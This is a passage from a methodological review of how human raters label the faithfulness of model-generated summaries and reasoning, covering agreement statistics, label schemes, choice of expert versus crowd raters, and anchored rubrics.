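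The warning signs also probably don't reveal the model's internal process. A model may carry out a step without writing it down, so a gap in the text is weak evidence that the explanation is false. Conversely, the carry-the-one explanation has no visible gap but still misdescribes what happened. Based on Shen and colleagues' counts, the experts also judged reasoning unfaithful more often when the model's answer was wrong (52%) than when it was correct (23%). Models may explain themselves less faithfully when they are wrong. But raters who can see a mistake may also find the reasoning less convincing and judge it unfaithful for that reason, which is the confusion Jacovi and Goldberg warn about.

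In *SpatialChain* (Sousa, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2026), six raters gave graded scores, rather than a yes or no, to models' reasoning about where objects were in a photograph. The photograph served as the source, and two raters scored each of the 198 items. Their scores for reasoning faithfulness had a Spearman correlation of 0.443, compared with 0.673 for their scores of whether the final answer was correct. Spearman correlation measures how similarly two people rank items, with 1 meaning an identical order.

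Agreement between two single raters, 0.443 in this study, is not a ceiling for other raters, human or automatic, although Sousa and colleagues treat it as one. Their language-model judge reached 0.574 against the raters' combined scores. Combining two people's scores cancels some of their individual noise, so a judge can agree with the합combined scores more closely than the two raters agree with each other. Sousa and colleagues also call faithfulness "intrinsically subjective", but some of the disagreement may come from their choice of items. They deliberately included many that the judge had given middling scores, and those are probably harder to put in order than clear successes and failures.

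| Study | Question | Raters per item | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Does the answer match the stated reasoning? | 3 of 8 | Fleiss's kappa 0.879 |
| Pham and colleagues | Does the supplied text support this step? | 2 of 4 | Cohen's kappa 0.82 |
| Sousa and colleagues | How faithful is the reasoning to the image? | 2 of 6 | Spearman correlation 0.443 |
| Shen and colleagues | Does the reasoning reflect the model's internal process? | The same 2 | Cohen's kappa 0.81 to 0.97, after discussion |

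These figures are not directly comparable. A Spearman correlation ignores consistent differences in severity, so a harsh rater and a lenient one can reach 1 without ever giving the same score. The raters, material and procedures also differed. The comparison within Sousa and colleagues' study is more informative because the same six people judged both faithfulness and correctness on the same items, and they agreed less about faithfulness. The first two rows show that people can agree well without discussing their answers when they are asked about something on the page. Only the last row concerns the internal process, and its kappa cannot show whether the experts were right about it.

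Automatic classifiers also give different results when they apply different definitions. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) took 10,276 cases in which a model had changed its answer to match a planted hint, and used three classifiers to label whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint. The first searched for set phrases such as "the professor suggested" and labelled 74.4% of the cases faithful. The second used the same search, passed the remaining cases to a panel of three language models, and labelled 82.6% faithful. The third, a single language model (Claude Sonnet 4), judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer and labelled 69.7% faithful.

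The gap was widest for hints that appealed to someone's opinion. Of 2,034 such cases, only the search-and-panel method called the reasoning faithful in 883, and only Claude Sonnet 4 did in two. Cohen's kappa was 0.06. Young attributes the gap to mentioning a hint being a weaker requirement than relying on it. The choice of method also changed how models ranked, with Qwen3.5-27B first under the panel method and seventh under Claude Sonnet 4. Young changed the classifier along with the definition, so the study doesn't show exactly how much each contributed. Still, the one-sided pattern is hard to explain as random error, and human raters who are not told whether a mention is enough could split in the same way.

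Even a precise question can measure something other than faithfulness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2026) argues that an explanation that fails to mention a hint is incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful. In some models, more than half of the explanations flagged for such omissions counted as faithful on other measures. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) concludes more broadly that these indirect measures rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. A label should therefore name what the rater checked, such as "answer matches reasoning", and separate experiments should test how that relates to the model's internal process.

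### Whether to allow a middle category

For sentences that a plain yes or no does not fit, Ding and colleagues add two labels, each with its own definition. Let D be the document, E be outside knowledge and s be the sentence under review:

- *Supported*: D entails s.
- *Contradicting*: D entails that s is false.
- *Out-Dependent*: D alone does not entail s, but D and E together do.
- *Fabricated*: D does not contradict s, but D and E together do not entail it.
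- *Ambiguous*: s or D has more than one reading, and different readings lead to different labels.

(They also divide supported sentences into explicit and implicit cases, and set aside sentences that make no factual claim.)

The green jacket sentence is Out-Dependent, because checking it requires a fact about golf that the article does not give. The factory sentence is Ambiguous, because no fact about the world can settle what "in 2007" refers to. Two graduate students applied the scheme to 412 summaries and labelled about 9% of sentences Out-Dependent, averaged across models. Even leading models such as GPT-5 produced unfaithful sentences about 6% of the time. A benchmark's rule on outside knowledge can therefore affect more sentences than the errors the benchmark was built to count.

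Pham and colleagues kept to two labels instead of adding a middle category, and made a rule that a step which brings in outside knowledge is unfaithful. Their annotators agreed well, which suggests that a clear rule can prevent much of the same disagreement as a middle category. However, the label no longer separates a correct background fact from an invention. If raters record Out-Dependent as its own category, later users can decide for themselves whether to count it as an error.

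Ambiguity is harder to remove with rules, as researchers learned from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski examined disagreement in five datasets for this task in 2019. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) summarises their finding that people inherently disagreed about particular examples, even though the datasets had high reported agreement. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) cites the same work as evidence that disagreements follow reproducible patterns based on legitimate differences in interpretation. Adding raters would not produce a single right answer for such items, and taking a majority vote would only hide the minority reading.

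*Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) sorts the causes of disagreement into uncertainty in what the sentences mean, gaps in the guidelines and the behaviour of annotators. An "ambiguous" label suits only the first, as when people differ over whether "technological advances" implies advances in electronics. If the guidelines don't cover rounding, the organisers should add a rule. If a rater has skipped half the document, someone needs to reread it.

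A loosely defined middle category mixes these cases together. FaithBench, an earlier benchmark, has a "Questionable" label for items whose classification "may differ depending on whom you ask". To apply it, raters have to predict other people's answers, and they can use it as easily when they have not found the relevant passage as when they have found two readings. Ding and colleagues report several annotation errors connected with FaithBench's middle categories, although they were also presenting their own scheme as an improvement.

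Their own scheme asks raters for evidence. To use Out-Dependent, a rater must cite a reliable web page that supplies the missing fact. To use Ambiguous, a rater applies the definitions to each reading and records every resulting label. A reviewer can then check whether both readings are possible, which is much harder when a rater only answers "unsure". The evidence also shows when two raters chose "ambiguous" because of different problems.

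A second annotator reviewed every label, but the final check, in which five language models looked for possible mistakes, skipped sentences labelled Ambiguous or Out-Dependent. This is reasonable, because disagreement with a model is weak evidence of a mistake when a sentence is already marked as unclear. But it also means there was one fewer check for careless uses of these two labels than for careless uses of "supported".

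Disagreements caused by real ambiguity should cluster on particular sentences, whoever rates them, while those caused by carelessness should cluster on particular raters or become more frequent late in a long session. Discussion can also help tell the two apart, because a rater who overlooked a passage will usually change the label when shown it. But the more persuasive rater may talk the other out of a reasonable interpretation, so the labels they gave before the discussion should be kept.

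### Working through the factory sentence

The summary's full sentence about the factory also reports an explosion at the plant in 2013. If raters give the whole sentence one label, the dispute over a date also determines how they judge the explosion, which the source supports on either reading. Labelling the explosion and the relocation separately limits the dispute to the relocation.

Splitting the text further can hide ambiguity from raters. If a sentence could mean either "the protests took place in 2007" or "the relocation took place in 2007", the person or program writing out the separate claims must choose one. Raters who see only the chosen claim will mark the first as supported or the second as unsupported, and may be completely confident either way because the claim itself is not ambiguous. Raters therefore need to see the original sentence beside any claim taken from it.

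The property being judged also matters, because it determines what a rater has to check. A rater who judges source faithfulness needs only the news report, while one who judges truth has to find out when the factory actually moved. Suppose the sentence is a step in a model's reasoning, and the model's final answer to "When was the plant relocated?" is 2007. The answer matches one reading of the reasoning, but the report does not support it. Raters cannot tell from the text whether the model took the year from the report or had already learned it in training.

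Raters who can choose only "supported" or "unsupported" must pick one reading of an ambiguous sentence without recording which. Ding and colleagues' labels let them record "supported if 2007 is the year of the protests, fabricated if it is the year of the move". If a reliable source confirmed that the factory moved in 2007, the label for the second reading would change to Out-Dependent.

The instruction to raters could then be short: "Judge the explosion and the relocation separately. Use only the news report. If the wording has two readings that lead to different labels, write down both and the label for each. If you cannot find the relevant passage, search again before you call the sentence ambiguous."

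## Choosing the raters

Many researchers prefer expert raters, but they define "expert" differently. In the studies below, the experts include doctors, lawyers, students who had written about summarisation, and the studies' own authors. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) raises the question of who should count as an expert annotator. It also cites a 2022 finding that only 7 of 71 papers on human evaluation of summaries described how they controlled the quality of the ratings.

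Expertise can mean at least three things. Subject knowledge is familiarity with what a text is about. For example, a specialist in Chinese industry may know when the factory left Xiamen. Labelling experience is familiarity with the task. Someone who has checked hundreds of summaries has learned to look out for a date that could belong to either of two events. Motivation is the willingness to read the whole news report before answering. Organisers can't observe motivation directly, so they screen people using a short test or their record on earlier jobs.

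A person can have any of these without the others. The specialist who knows when the factory moved may skim the report and answer from memory, which the instructions forbid.

### Crowd workers and summarisation researchers

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) compared crowd workers with experts, and researchers still cite it as a reason to hire experts. Five crowd workers and three experts rated each of 16 models' summaries of 100 news articles. They scored every summary from 1 to 5 for consistency (whether the article supports it), coherence, fluency and relevance. The crowd workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. Each had at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 97% or more. The experts had written about summarisation, two in conference papers and one in an undergraduate thesis. Both groups had the same instructions.

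| Group | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 0.49 |
| Experts, first round | 0.41 |
| Experts, second round | 0.71 |

In the first round, the experts agreed with one another slightly less than the crowd workers did. In the second, they reviewed cases where two experts' scores differed by more than two points. If two of the three scores were within a point of each other, only the expert with the outlying score looked again; otherwise all three did. They could see one another's first-round scores. Fabbri and colleagues recognised that this might pull scores towards the group's average, and told the experts to remain critical.

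The version of alpha they used squares the differences between scores, so a three-point gap counts nine times as much as a one-point gap. The second round therefore targeted the disagreements that lowered alpha most. The crowd workers had no second round, and their alpha would probably have risen too if they had compared scores and revised the outliers. The difference between 0.71 and 0.49 is therefore a comparison of two procedures as much as of two groups of people. Both figures also cover all four qualities together, so neither measures agreement on faithfulness alone.

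Better evidence for using experts is that the crowd workers, although they agreed moderately well with one another, were rating something other than what the experts were rating. When Fabbri and colleagues averaged each group's scores for each summary, the correlation between the two groups was close to zero. The groups differed, for example, on two summaries of a story about a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover. One kept to the facts but repeated words, and the other contained factual errors. The experts gave them 5.0 and 2.0 for consistency, while the crowd gave them 3.2 and 3.4. Fabbri and colleagues picked these examples by hand, but the near-zero correlation covers the whole dataset. The crowd workers' scores were also similar across the four qualities, as if each worker had scored a single general impression.

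Later researchers have read this study more simply, as a reason to avoid crowd workers. *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024) cites it as grounds for hiring three master's students with experience of opinion summarisation in place of crowd workers. The students also had a second round, in which they discussed and re-evaluated scores that were two or more points apart. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) concludes that only experts are suitable, citing how similarly Fabbri and colleagues' experts ranked systems for relevance. But relevance is a different quality from faithfulness, and if those rankings use the second-round scores, the revisions explain some of the similarity.

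Experts have shown an advantage on a yes-or-no question about support before any discussion. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) re-labelled items from four datasets that ask whether one text is factually consistent with another. Two of the authors served as the experts and independently labelled 222 items on which language models had contradicted the original label. Separately, three MTurk workers labelled each of 400 items.

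The crowd's Fleiss's kappa was 0.07 overall and −0.004 on the disputed items. The experts, who saw only disputed items, reached 0.49 working alone and 0.85 after discussing their differences. The fairest comparison is between 0.49 and −0.004, because both figures are for disputed items rated without discussion, and it clearly favours the experts. Discussion then raised the experts' kappa by a further 0.36.

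Nahum and colleagues deliberately compared two extremes, experts and untrained crowd workers. The crowd workers needed only minimal qualifications, but they had to write an explanation for each label, and the researchers rejected clearly invalid work. Workers who completed more items were more accurate, perhaps because practice helped or because careful people stayed longer. The study did not include trained crowd workers, whom Nahum and colleagues place between the two groups in cost and quality.

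### What different groups found in the same stories

In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) tested several groups of raters on texts where errors are easy to miss. They collected 32 short stories by amateur writers on Reddit, averaging 767 words, and had language models write three summaries of each, 96 in total. In one story, the narrator visits the grave of a mother who had been cruel, and all three models described the visit as fond.

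Subbiah and colleagues first asked four MTurk workers and four freelancers from Upwork whether each summary was faithful. A summary passed if at least three of the four workers in each group accepted it. The MTurk workers passed 97% of summaries and the Upwork workers 64%. When the authors did the task themselves, they passed 45%. The 64% and 45% figures match the results for a subset of 33 summaries. On all 96, the authors passed 55%.

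The groups with pass rates of 97%, 64% and 45% differed in procedure as well as expertise. The freelancers voted, whereas three authors resolved every disagreement by discussion. Three other Upwork workers, none of them researchers on the project, had qualified through a test and judged the summaries sentence by sentence. They passed 55% of the same subset, about halfway between the first Upwork group and the authors. The MTurk workers do not appear to have taken the test, so their result doesn't show that screened MTurk workers would be unsuitable.

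The test used a story in which an old friend confides in the narrator over whiskey, and the last line reveals that the narrator is dead. Candidates had to notice that the friend's promotion in a summary was invented, accept the twist as correct, and recognise the summary's last sentence as commentary. Those who got everything right could join the project.

The three screened freelancers reached a Fleiss's kappa of 0.85 on sentences. The three authors reached 0.27 on whole summaries before their discussion, with all three agreeing on 46% of them. The 46% and the 0.27 describe the same result. Whenever three people split over a yes-or-no question, one of the three possible pairs still matches, so the average agreement between pairs was 0.46 + 0.54/3 = 0.64. If "faithful" and "unfaithful" were about equally common, chance agreement was 0.50:

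kappa = (0.64 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.28

These figures do not show that the freelancers were three times as reliable as the authors, because raters can agree on nearly every sentence and still split over the whole summary, as with the clause labels described earlier. Raters can also agree that a summary is unfaithful without agreeing on a single error, as when three raters each object to a different sentence.

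Subbiah and colleagues also had three more Upwork workers judge whole summaries, with suggestions from GPT-4. The workers' kappa was 0.23, close to the authors' 0.27. Agreement within each group was similarly poor when raters gave one verdict per summary, so the gap between 0.85 and 0.27 is probably due more to the unit of judgement than to who the raters were. The GPT-4 suggestions may have added some disagreement, though.

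The kappa of 0.85 may overstate how well the screened freelancers agreed on faithfulness. They found 35 unfaithful summaries, counting a summary as unfaithful when at least two raters rejected the same sentence. In 21 of the 35, the third rater had accepted every sentence that the other two rejected. With about 500 sentences in total and only two labels, a kappa of 0.85 would then require all three raters to reject about 38 sentences in the other 14 summaries, and no sentence to be rejected by only one rater. A likelier explanation is that the calculation included a third label, which raters could use to mark a sentence as commentary. Lines about "the power of a small act of kindness" are easy to recognise as commentary, so agreement on them would raise kappa.

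Comparing the labels shows more than comparing the kappas. The published counts give this table for the screened freelancers and the authors, after the authors' discussion:

| | Authors: faithful | Authors: unfaithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers: faithful | 42 | 19 | 61 |
| Freelancers: unfaithful | 11 | 24 | 35 |
| Total | 53 | 43 | 96 |

The authors found 19 unfaithful summaries that the freelancers had labelled faithful, and missed 11 that the freelancers had caught. Cohen's kappa between the two sets of labels was 0.36. A project that hired only one of these groups would have had no sign in its final labels of the errors it had missed.

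### The expanded answer key

In a third procedure, GPT-4 listed possible inconsistencies in each summary, and the Upwork workers wrote whether they agreed with each one before giving a verdict. The prompt did not allow GPT-4 to report no inconsistencies, so it had to list some even for faithful summaries.

Some of these objections convinced workers who should have rejected them. In one story, a woman curses the narrator's father, with the narrator as the "vessel", and the narrator says outright that the woman "cursed me to this life". GPT-4 suggested that it was wrong to call the narrator a victim because the curse was on the father, and the workers agreed.

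Subbiah and colleagues combined all three sets of labels into an expanded answer key with 60 unfaithful summaries. The counts below follow from their published percentages.

| Procedure | Unfaithful summaries found, of 60 | False alarms, of 36 faithful summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Screened freelancers, sentence by sentence | 35 | 0 |
| Authors, with discussion | 43 | 0 |
| Freelancers with GPT-4 suggestions | 50 | 15 |

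The two zeros result from how the key was made. Subbiah and colleagues accepted every objection raised by the screened freelancers or the authors, so neither group could be wrong when it objected. They reviewed the objections from the GPT-4 procedure and threw out the ones they considered mistaken. The key can therefore show errors that each group missed, but it can't fairly rank the groups by accuracy, especially because the authors who built it were one of those groups.

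Some entries are debatable. One summary mentions a terrier "named Tomorrow". In the story, the dog only believes that this is its name, because a girl tells it that she will see it tomorrow. Only the authors marked this as an error, and a reader taking the dog's point of view might reasonably accept the sentence.

The GPT-4 procedure gives some outside support for the authors' extra findings. It flagged 15 of the 19 summaries that only the authors had rejected, and 9 of the 11 that only the screened freelancers had rejected. It also flagged half of the 42 summaries that both groups had passed, but the higher rate of about four-fifths for summaries that just one group had rejected suggests that most of those rejections were probably sound. The procedure also exposed six unfaithful summaries that nobody else had found. In one summary, a man turns a woman down and calls her a Karen, but in the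 story his husband says it.

Help from a model did not reliably improve human judgement. On the 33-summary subset, Subbiah and colleagues also gave Upwork workers either a critique written by Claude or arguments from GPT-4 for and against one possible error. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of faithful and unfaithful summaries labelled correctly, on which guessing scores about 50. Unaided workers scored 74, those with a critique 49, and those with arguments on both sides 63. Workers given the list of possible errors scored 86 on this subset, level with the authors, but only 66 on the other 63 summaries.

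### Which kind of expertise the studies varied

| Groups compared | Subject knowledge | Task experience | Motivation or screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabbri and colleagues: MTurk workers and researchers | Not varied | Varied | Probably varied |
| Nahum and colleagues: MTurk workers and two authors | Not varied | Varied | Varied |
| Subbiah and colleagues: MTurk and Upwork workers | Not varied | Not measured | Probably varied |
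| Subbiah and colleagues: Upwork workers and three authors | Not varied | Varied | Varied |

The texts were news reports, amateur stories and general-knowledge passages, none of which requires specialist knowledge. The "experts" knew about language models or summarisation. Subbiah and colleagues say they considered themselves experts because they had experience of faithfulness research and were motivated to label thoughtfully. They had both advantages, so the study can't show which of them mattered. Authors also know what their study is meant to show, which may help them concentrate but may also influence their borderline verdicts.

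These comparisons therefore support hiring people who know the task and care about the result. They provide no evidence about subject knowledge, which most people would expect an expert-only cohort to have.

### Specialists in medicine and law

Recent studies in medicine and law use subject specialists as raters, but they mostly report agreement among specialists alone. These figures can't show what the specialists' knowledge contributed, because lay raters might have agreed just as well on the same items.

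The same limit applies to *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, whose kappa of 0.93 appeared earlier. Its two annotators were task specialists with experience of evaluating retrieval systems. The paper calls them domain experts, but the questions came from general-knowledge datasets and the instructions ruled out outside knowledge. No lay group rated the same 50 answers.

That kappa is also weaker evidence of agreement than it appears. It compares only which half of the 0-to-1 scale each score falls in, so scores of 0.55 and 1 count as a match. On 50 answers, it corresponds to a single disagreement, with one annotator placing eight answers in the lower half and the other nine. A second disagreement would have reduced kappa to about 0.86. The original scores still show good agreement, with the two annotators within 0.1 of each other on 80% of answers.

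Medical training doesn't guarantee high agreement between raters. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), two doctors checked facts from generated conclusions against systematic reviews, which survey the medical evidence on a question. They agreed on 69% of the facts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, and a third doctor settled the rest. In *PlainQAFact* (2025), expert annotators labelled 2,740 sentences from plain-language summaries as either simplifying the scientific abstract or adding new material, with a kappa of 0.43. But two evaluators with medical backgrounds reached 0.82 to 0.86 when labelling hallucinations at three stages of a model's reasoning in *ClinHallu* (2026).

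Part of this range is probably due to differences in what raters were asked to judge. In *ReLay* (2026), three medical annotators judged 77 individual claims from summaries of research, and each pair agreed on 86% to 90% of them. When four medical annotators judged whether whole summaries reinforced bias, agreement between pairs ranged from 40% to 100%. Medical knowledge could help raters judge the claims, but it doesn't define what counts as bias.

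Preparation can matter as well. The medical experts in *PERCS* (2025) reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.99 on errors in 420 sentences. They had first completed two rounds of calibration on 32 other summaries and met to reconcile their interpretations, so the figure reflects their training on the task as well as their medical knowledge. PERCS also recruited readers to match its four intended audiences, but each reader judged 50 summaries written for their own audience, so comparing readers across audiences would mix differences between the readers with differences between the texts.

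Even where specialists usually agree, one specialist may be a poor substitute for several. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) compared a single physician with the majority verdict of seven and found a kappa of 0.67 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.83). The physicians checked whether summaries included certain key facts, which is a test of completeness rather than of whether the source supports the summary, but like faithfulness labelling, it required them to compare two clinical texts.

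Legal experts can disagree about the standard they are applying. In *Summarisation of German Judgments in conjunction with a Class-based Evaluation* (2025), overall agreement was substantial, but the experts differed somewhat on what counts as an error in legal reasoning. In another category, they disagreed about eight summaries made entirely of sentences copied from the judgments. The study suggests that they may have differed over the use of established legal terms. Lay raters who checked only whether the sentences appeared in the source might have rarely disagreed.

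Narrower questions seem to help lawyers too. Three people with China's legal professional qualification independently labelled 2,391 rubric items for *LexAgentHallu* (2026), which reports high agreement and takes this as a sign that the items were well defined. That is plausible, but the result doesn't show whether someone without the qualification could have applied them.

### Cost and when a screened non-expert is enough

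Subbiah and colleagues paid each of the three screened freelancers $100 to label all 96 summaries, or about $3 per summary for the whole panel. The authors' own labelling took about ten hours in total. At an illustrative $50 an hour, that would cost $500 if they shared the ten hours and $1,500 if each author spent ten hours, compared with $300 for the freelancers. The extra money would have raised the number of unfaithful summaries found from 35 to 43 out of 60, though the authors' figure also includes the benefit of discussion.

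Careful crowd work can be expensive. *UniSumEval* (2024) admitted only MTurk workers who had at least 1,000 accepted tasks and an approval rate above 95%, and who then answered all ten questions correctly on a test resembling the real work. Workers who delivered 500 high-quality annotations in a row earned a $25 bonus. Labelling 2,025 summaries cost more than $30,000, or about $15 per summary, although that covered judgements of three different qualities.

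Testing raters on the task itself seems more worthwhile than setting stricter approval requirements. Fabbri and colleagues required ten times as many approved tasks as UniSumEval, yet their crowd workers' scores were almost unrelated to the experts'. Approvals show that previous clients accepted someone's work, but many of those tasks may have had nothing to do with reading, let alone finding unsupported sentences. However, none of these studies compared the two kinds of screening on the same labelling job.

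Non-experts are a reasonable choice when the source and the text are written for general readers and the rules exclude outside knowledge. *Gavel* (2026) used four American undergraduates with a basic familiarity with legal cases to label summaries of lawsuits. It did not require legal training because the summaries were written for lay readers and the students only had to extract information from them. The researchers taught the students terms such as "decree" and "settlement" and went through 26 checklist items with them. When the students compared single pieces of information, their Fleiss's kappa was 0.57, so this training did not remove all disagreement. Their kappa was still slightly higher than the two doctors' 0.52, though the doctors' task was different and probably harder.

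Specialist raters are easier to justify when judging what the source implies requires professional knowledge. Suppose a hospital record reports that a patient's creatinine doubled, and a summary says the patient's kidney function got worse. A doctor can see that the record strongly implies this, while a lay rater may find no mention of kidneys and mark the sentence as unsupported. Asking more lay raters wouldn't help, because they would probably make the same mistake. Even with specialists, the instructions must state whether this kind of inference counts as support.

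A project can also save specialists for the difficult items. In Nahum and colleagues' study, two of the authors examined only the 222 of 640 items on which the models disagreed with the original label. When the models were more than 95% confident that a label was wrong, the two authors agreed with the models over two-thirds of the time. Like Seo and colleagues' re-check, this method misses mistakes that the models and the original raters share, but checking a random sample of the undisputed items would give some idea of how common those mistakes are.

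### Agreement from a shared blind spot

A small panel can agree for the wrong reason, as it could on the summary that credited Jack Nicklaus with six Masters wins. Three golf followers would probably all mark it as supported because they know what a green jacket means. If the instructions exclude outside knowledge, all three would be wrong despite agreeing perfectly. Three people who know nothing about golf would also agree perfectly, but on the opposite label. Only a mixed panel would disagree, and the organisers would see from its lower kappa that the label depends on a fact missing from the article.

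Many expert panels are small and similar in this way. The author panels had two or three members who worked on the same project and had presumably discussed what counts as an error before they labelled anything. Doctors with similar training may fill the same gap in a patient record without noticing that they have done so. Discussion can't correct a mistake that every rater has made, and it may produce a unanimous label that later users trust more than they should.

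Screening can also narrow the range of interpretations on a panel. If a test includes a sentence with two defensible readings but accepts only one, the people who pass are those who read it as the organisers did. They will agree with one another, and with the organisers, more often than equally careful readers outside the project would. The test for the story summaries mostly avoided this problem by using a detail that was clearly invented, the friend's promotion.

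The overlap between two panels' findings gives a rough estimate of how many unfaithful summaries both missed. The screened freelancers found 35, including 24 of the 43 (56%) that the authors identified. If they caught the same share of all the unfaithful summaries, there were about 63 in total. The two groups together had found 54, so about nine escaped both, and the workers with GPT-4's suggestions then found six more. This estimate assumes that every objection was correct and that the two groups missed errors independently. If some errors were hard for everyone to see, the true number would be higher.

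## Writing the rubric and its anchors

Even well-chosen raters who notice exactly the same errors can give different scores if the rubric doesn't define what separates a 3 from a 4.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces rubrics back to educational assessment and sorts them by how finely they divide a judgement. A holistic rubric gives one overall score, an analytic rubric a score for each quality, and an atomic rubric a yes or no for each small criterion. A bare five-point faithfulness scale is holistic and gives raters very little guidance.

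### Rewriting a five-point scale

Suppose a customer asks about a subscription, and the company's help page has three sentences:

1. The Plus plan costs £12 a month.
2. You can cancel at any time.
3. Plus customers can email our support team, which answers most messages within one working day.

A chatbot replies: "The Plus plan costs £144 a year, including VAT. You can cancel at any time, and the support team answers emails within one working day."

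The bare scale runs from 1 ("not at all faithful") to 5 ("completely faithful"). A rater could defend almost any score above 1. The reply is right about cancelling, but the page doesn't mention VAT or a yearly price, and the chatbot has changed "most messages" to all messages.

The first improvement is to define each rating by something raters can see. They split the reply into claims and label each one. A claim is *supported* if it follows from the page, *altered* if the page covers the point but the claim goes further, and *unfounded* if the page contradicts it or doesn't cover the point.

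| Score | Anchor |
|---|---|
| 5 | Supported claims only |
| 4 | One altered claim, no unfounded ones |
| 3 | Two or more altered claims, no unfounded ones |
| 2 | One unfounded claim |
| 1 | Two or more unfounded claims |

Every reply now fits exactly one row, but raters may disagree as much as before. A lenient rater could give a 5, treating £144 as simple arithmetic, VAT as common knowledge and the missing "most" as minor, while a strict rater could give a 1 because both the yearly price and the VAT are unfounded.

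The next step is to add a pair of borderline examples at each boundary.

| Boundary | Higher score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 4 | "Support usually replies within a working day." Supported. | "Support replies within a working day." Altered, because "most" is missing. |
| 4 or 3 | "Support always replies within a working day, guaranteed." One altered fact, stated twice. | "Support always replies within a working day, and the plan will always cost £12." Two altered facts. |
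| 3 or 2 | "The plan will always cost £12, and support replies within an hour." Two altered facts, because the page covers both points. | "The plan will always cost £12, and you can phone support." The page doesn't mention phones, so one claim is unfounded. |
| 2 or 1 | "You can phone support and speak to someone by telephone." One invented fact, stated twice. | "You can phone support, and you get a refund if you cancel." Two invented facts. |

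The lenient rater now has to label the reply time as altered, which lowers the score from 5 to 4. The strict rater still gives a 1, because none of the examples covers arithmetic or outside knowledge. That takes three rules:

- Accept a claim that follows from the page by arithmetic or by the ordinary meaning of its words.
- Label a claim unfounded if it needs any other fact from outside the page. If you believe it is true, tick a separate box.
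- Accept a claim that repeats a mistake on the page.

Under these rules, the yearly price is supported and the VAT claim is unfounded, so both raters give a 2. The separate box distinguishes a correct background fact from an invented claim, as Ding and colleagues' Out-Dependent label does.

Finally, raters must cite the passage behind each label.

| Claim | Passage | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The plan costs £144 a year | Sentence 1, times 12 | Supported |
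| The price includes VAT | None found | Unfounded, probably true |
| You can cancel at any time | Sentence 2 | Supported |
| Support answers within one working day | Sentence 3, without "most" | Altered |

The citations let the organisers find mistakes that don't change the score. A rater who overlooked the word "most" would still give this reply a 2, because the VAT claim alone determines the score. The organisers would notice the oversight only by comparing the raters' tables.

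An invented example can show where disagreement comes from, but not how often real raters would follow the rules.

### An anchored rubric for clinical summaries

*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) presents one such rubric, the PDSQI-9, for judging language models' summaries of patient records. Nine people, including doctors, software developers and data scientists, wrote it over three rounds. Three senior doctors then tried it out, and the panel revised it until they agreed on the definitions and scoring instructions.

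The rubric covers nine qualities, most of them on five-point scales with an anchor at every point. A summary scores 5 for accuracy if raters can trace every assertion back to the notes. It scores 4 if an assertion doesn't match the source or its timing but is still correct about the diagnosis or treatment, and 3 if an assertion appears in the wrong context. One major error with an overt falsification or fabrication lowers the score to 2, and several lower it to 1.

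The rubric also has a rule for errors in the source. If a doctor's note contains a clinically implausible statement and the model repeats it, raters don't count it as a fabrication or falsification. Without this rule, they could reasonably have counted it as an error, because the rubric defines an accurate summary as "true and free of incorrect information".

Some boundaries are still unclear. The anchors for 3 and 4 both begin with "at least one" assertion, and no rule covers a summary with one error of each kind. Raters also need clinical judgement to tell a wrong context from a harmless mismatch.

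Seven doctors, who had trained on shared cases, completed 779 evaluations. The study reports an overall ICC of 0.867 and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.575. These look contradictory, but the ICC describes the average score of five raters, which is steadier than any one rater's score. A standard formula converts it to an estimate for a single rater. For accuracy, where the ICC was 0.791, the calculation is:

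single-rater ICC = 0.791 / (5 − 4 × 0.791) ≈ 0.43

| Quality | ICC, average of five raters | ICC, single rater (estimated) | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 0.947 | 0.78 | 0.765 |
| Accuracy | 0.791 | 0.43 | 0.394 |
| Clear language | 0.500 | 0.17 | 0.146 |
| Overall | 0.867 | 0.57 | 0.575 |

Single raters agreed only modestly on accuracy, the quality closest to source faithfulness, despite their medical training, detailed anchors and practice. They agreed much better on citations, probably in part because a missing or incorrect citation is easier to see than a subtle change of clinical context. Another likely reason is that accuracy scores clustered at 4 and 5, while citation scores were spread across the scale. Clustering leaves fewer real differences for raters to agree on, which lowers both coefficients.

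A yes/no question in the same rubric produced even less agreement. Raters judged whether a summary needed abstraction, meaning a synthesis of the facts instead of a list. They had a definition and an example about poorly controlled diabetes, but they were unanimous on only 8.5% of 117 summaries. Five people tossing coins would be unanimous on about 6%. The diabetes example showed a clear case, which doesn't help a rater decide how much synthesis a less obvious one needs.

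None of the doctors worked without the anchors, so the study can't show how much the anchors helped.

Agreement can still be uneven when a rubric is split into yes/no items. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three people applied checklists to 100 pairs of model responses. Kappa between the annotators was 0.619 for individual items. Their agreement with a language-model judge was high for expert depth, moderate for whether a response contained unsupported specifics, and low for two aspects of style.

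### Can outsiders apply the anchors?

People who write a rubric together usually agree when they use it, because they remember what they meant. A better test is whether strangers can apply it from the written guide. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) reports this test for a rubric meant to measure how often comforting words in chatbots' advice displace the practical help a user asked for.

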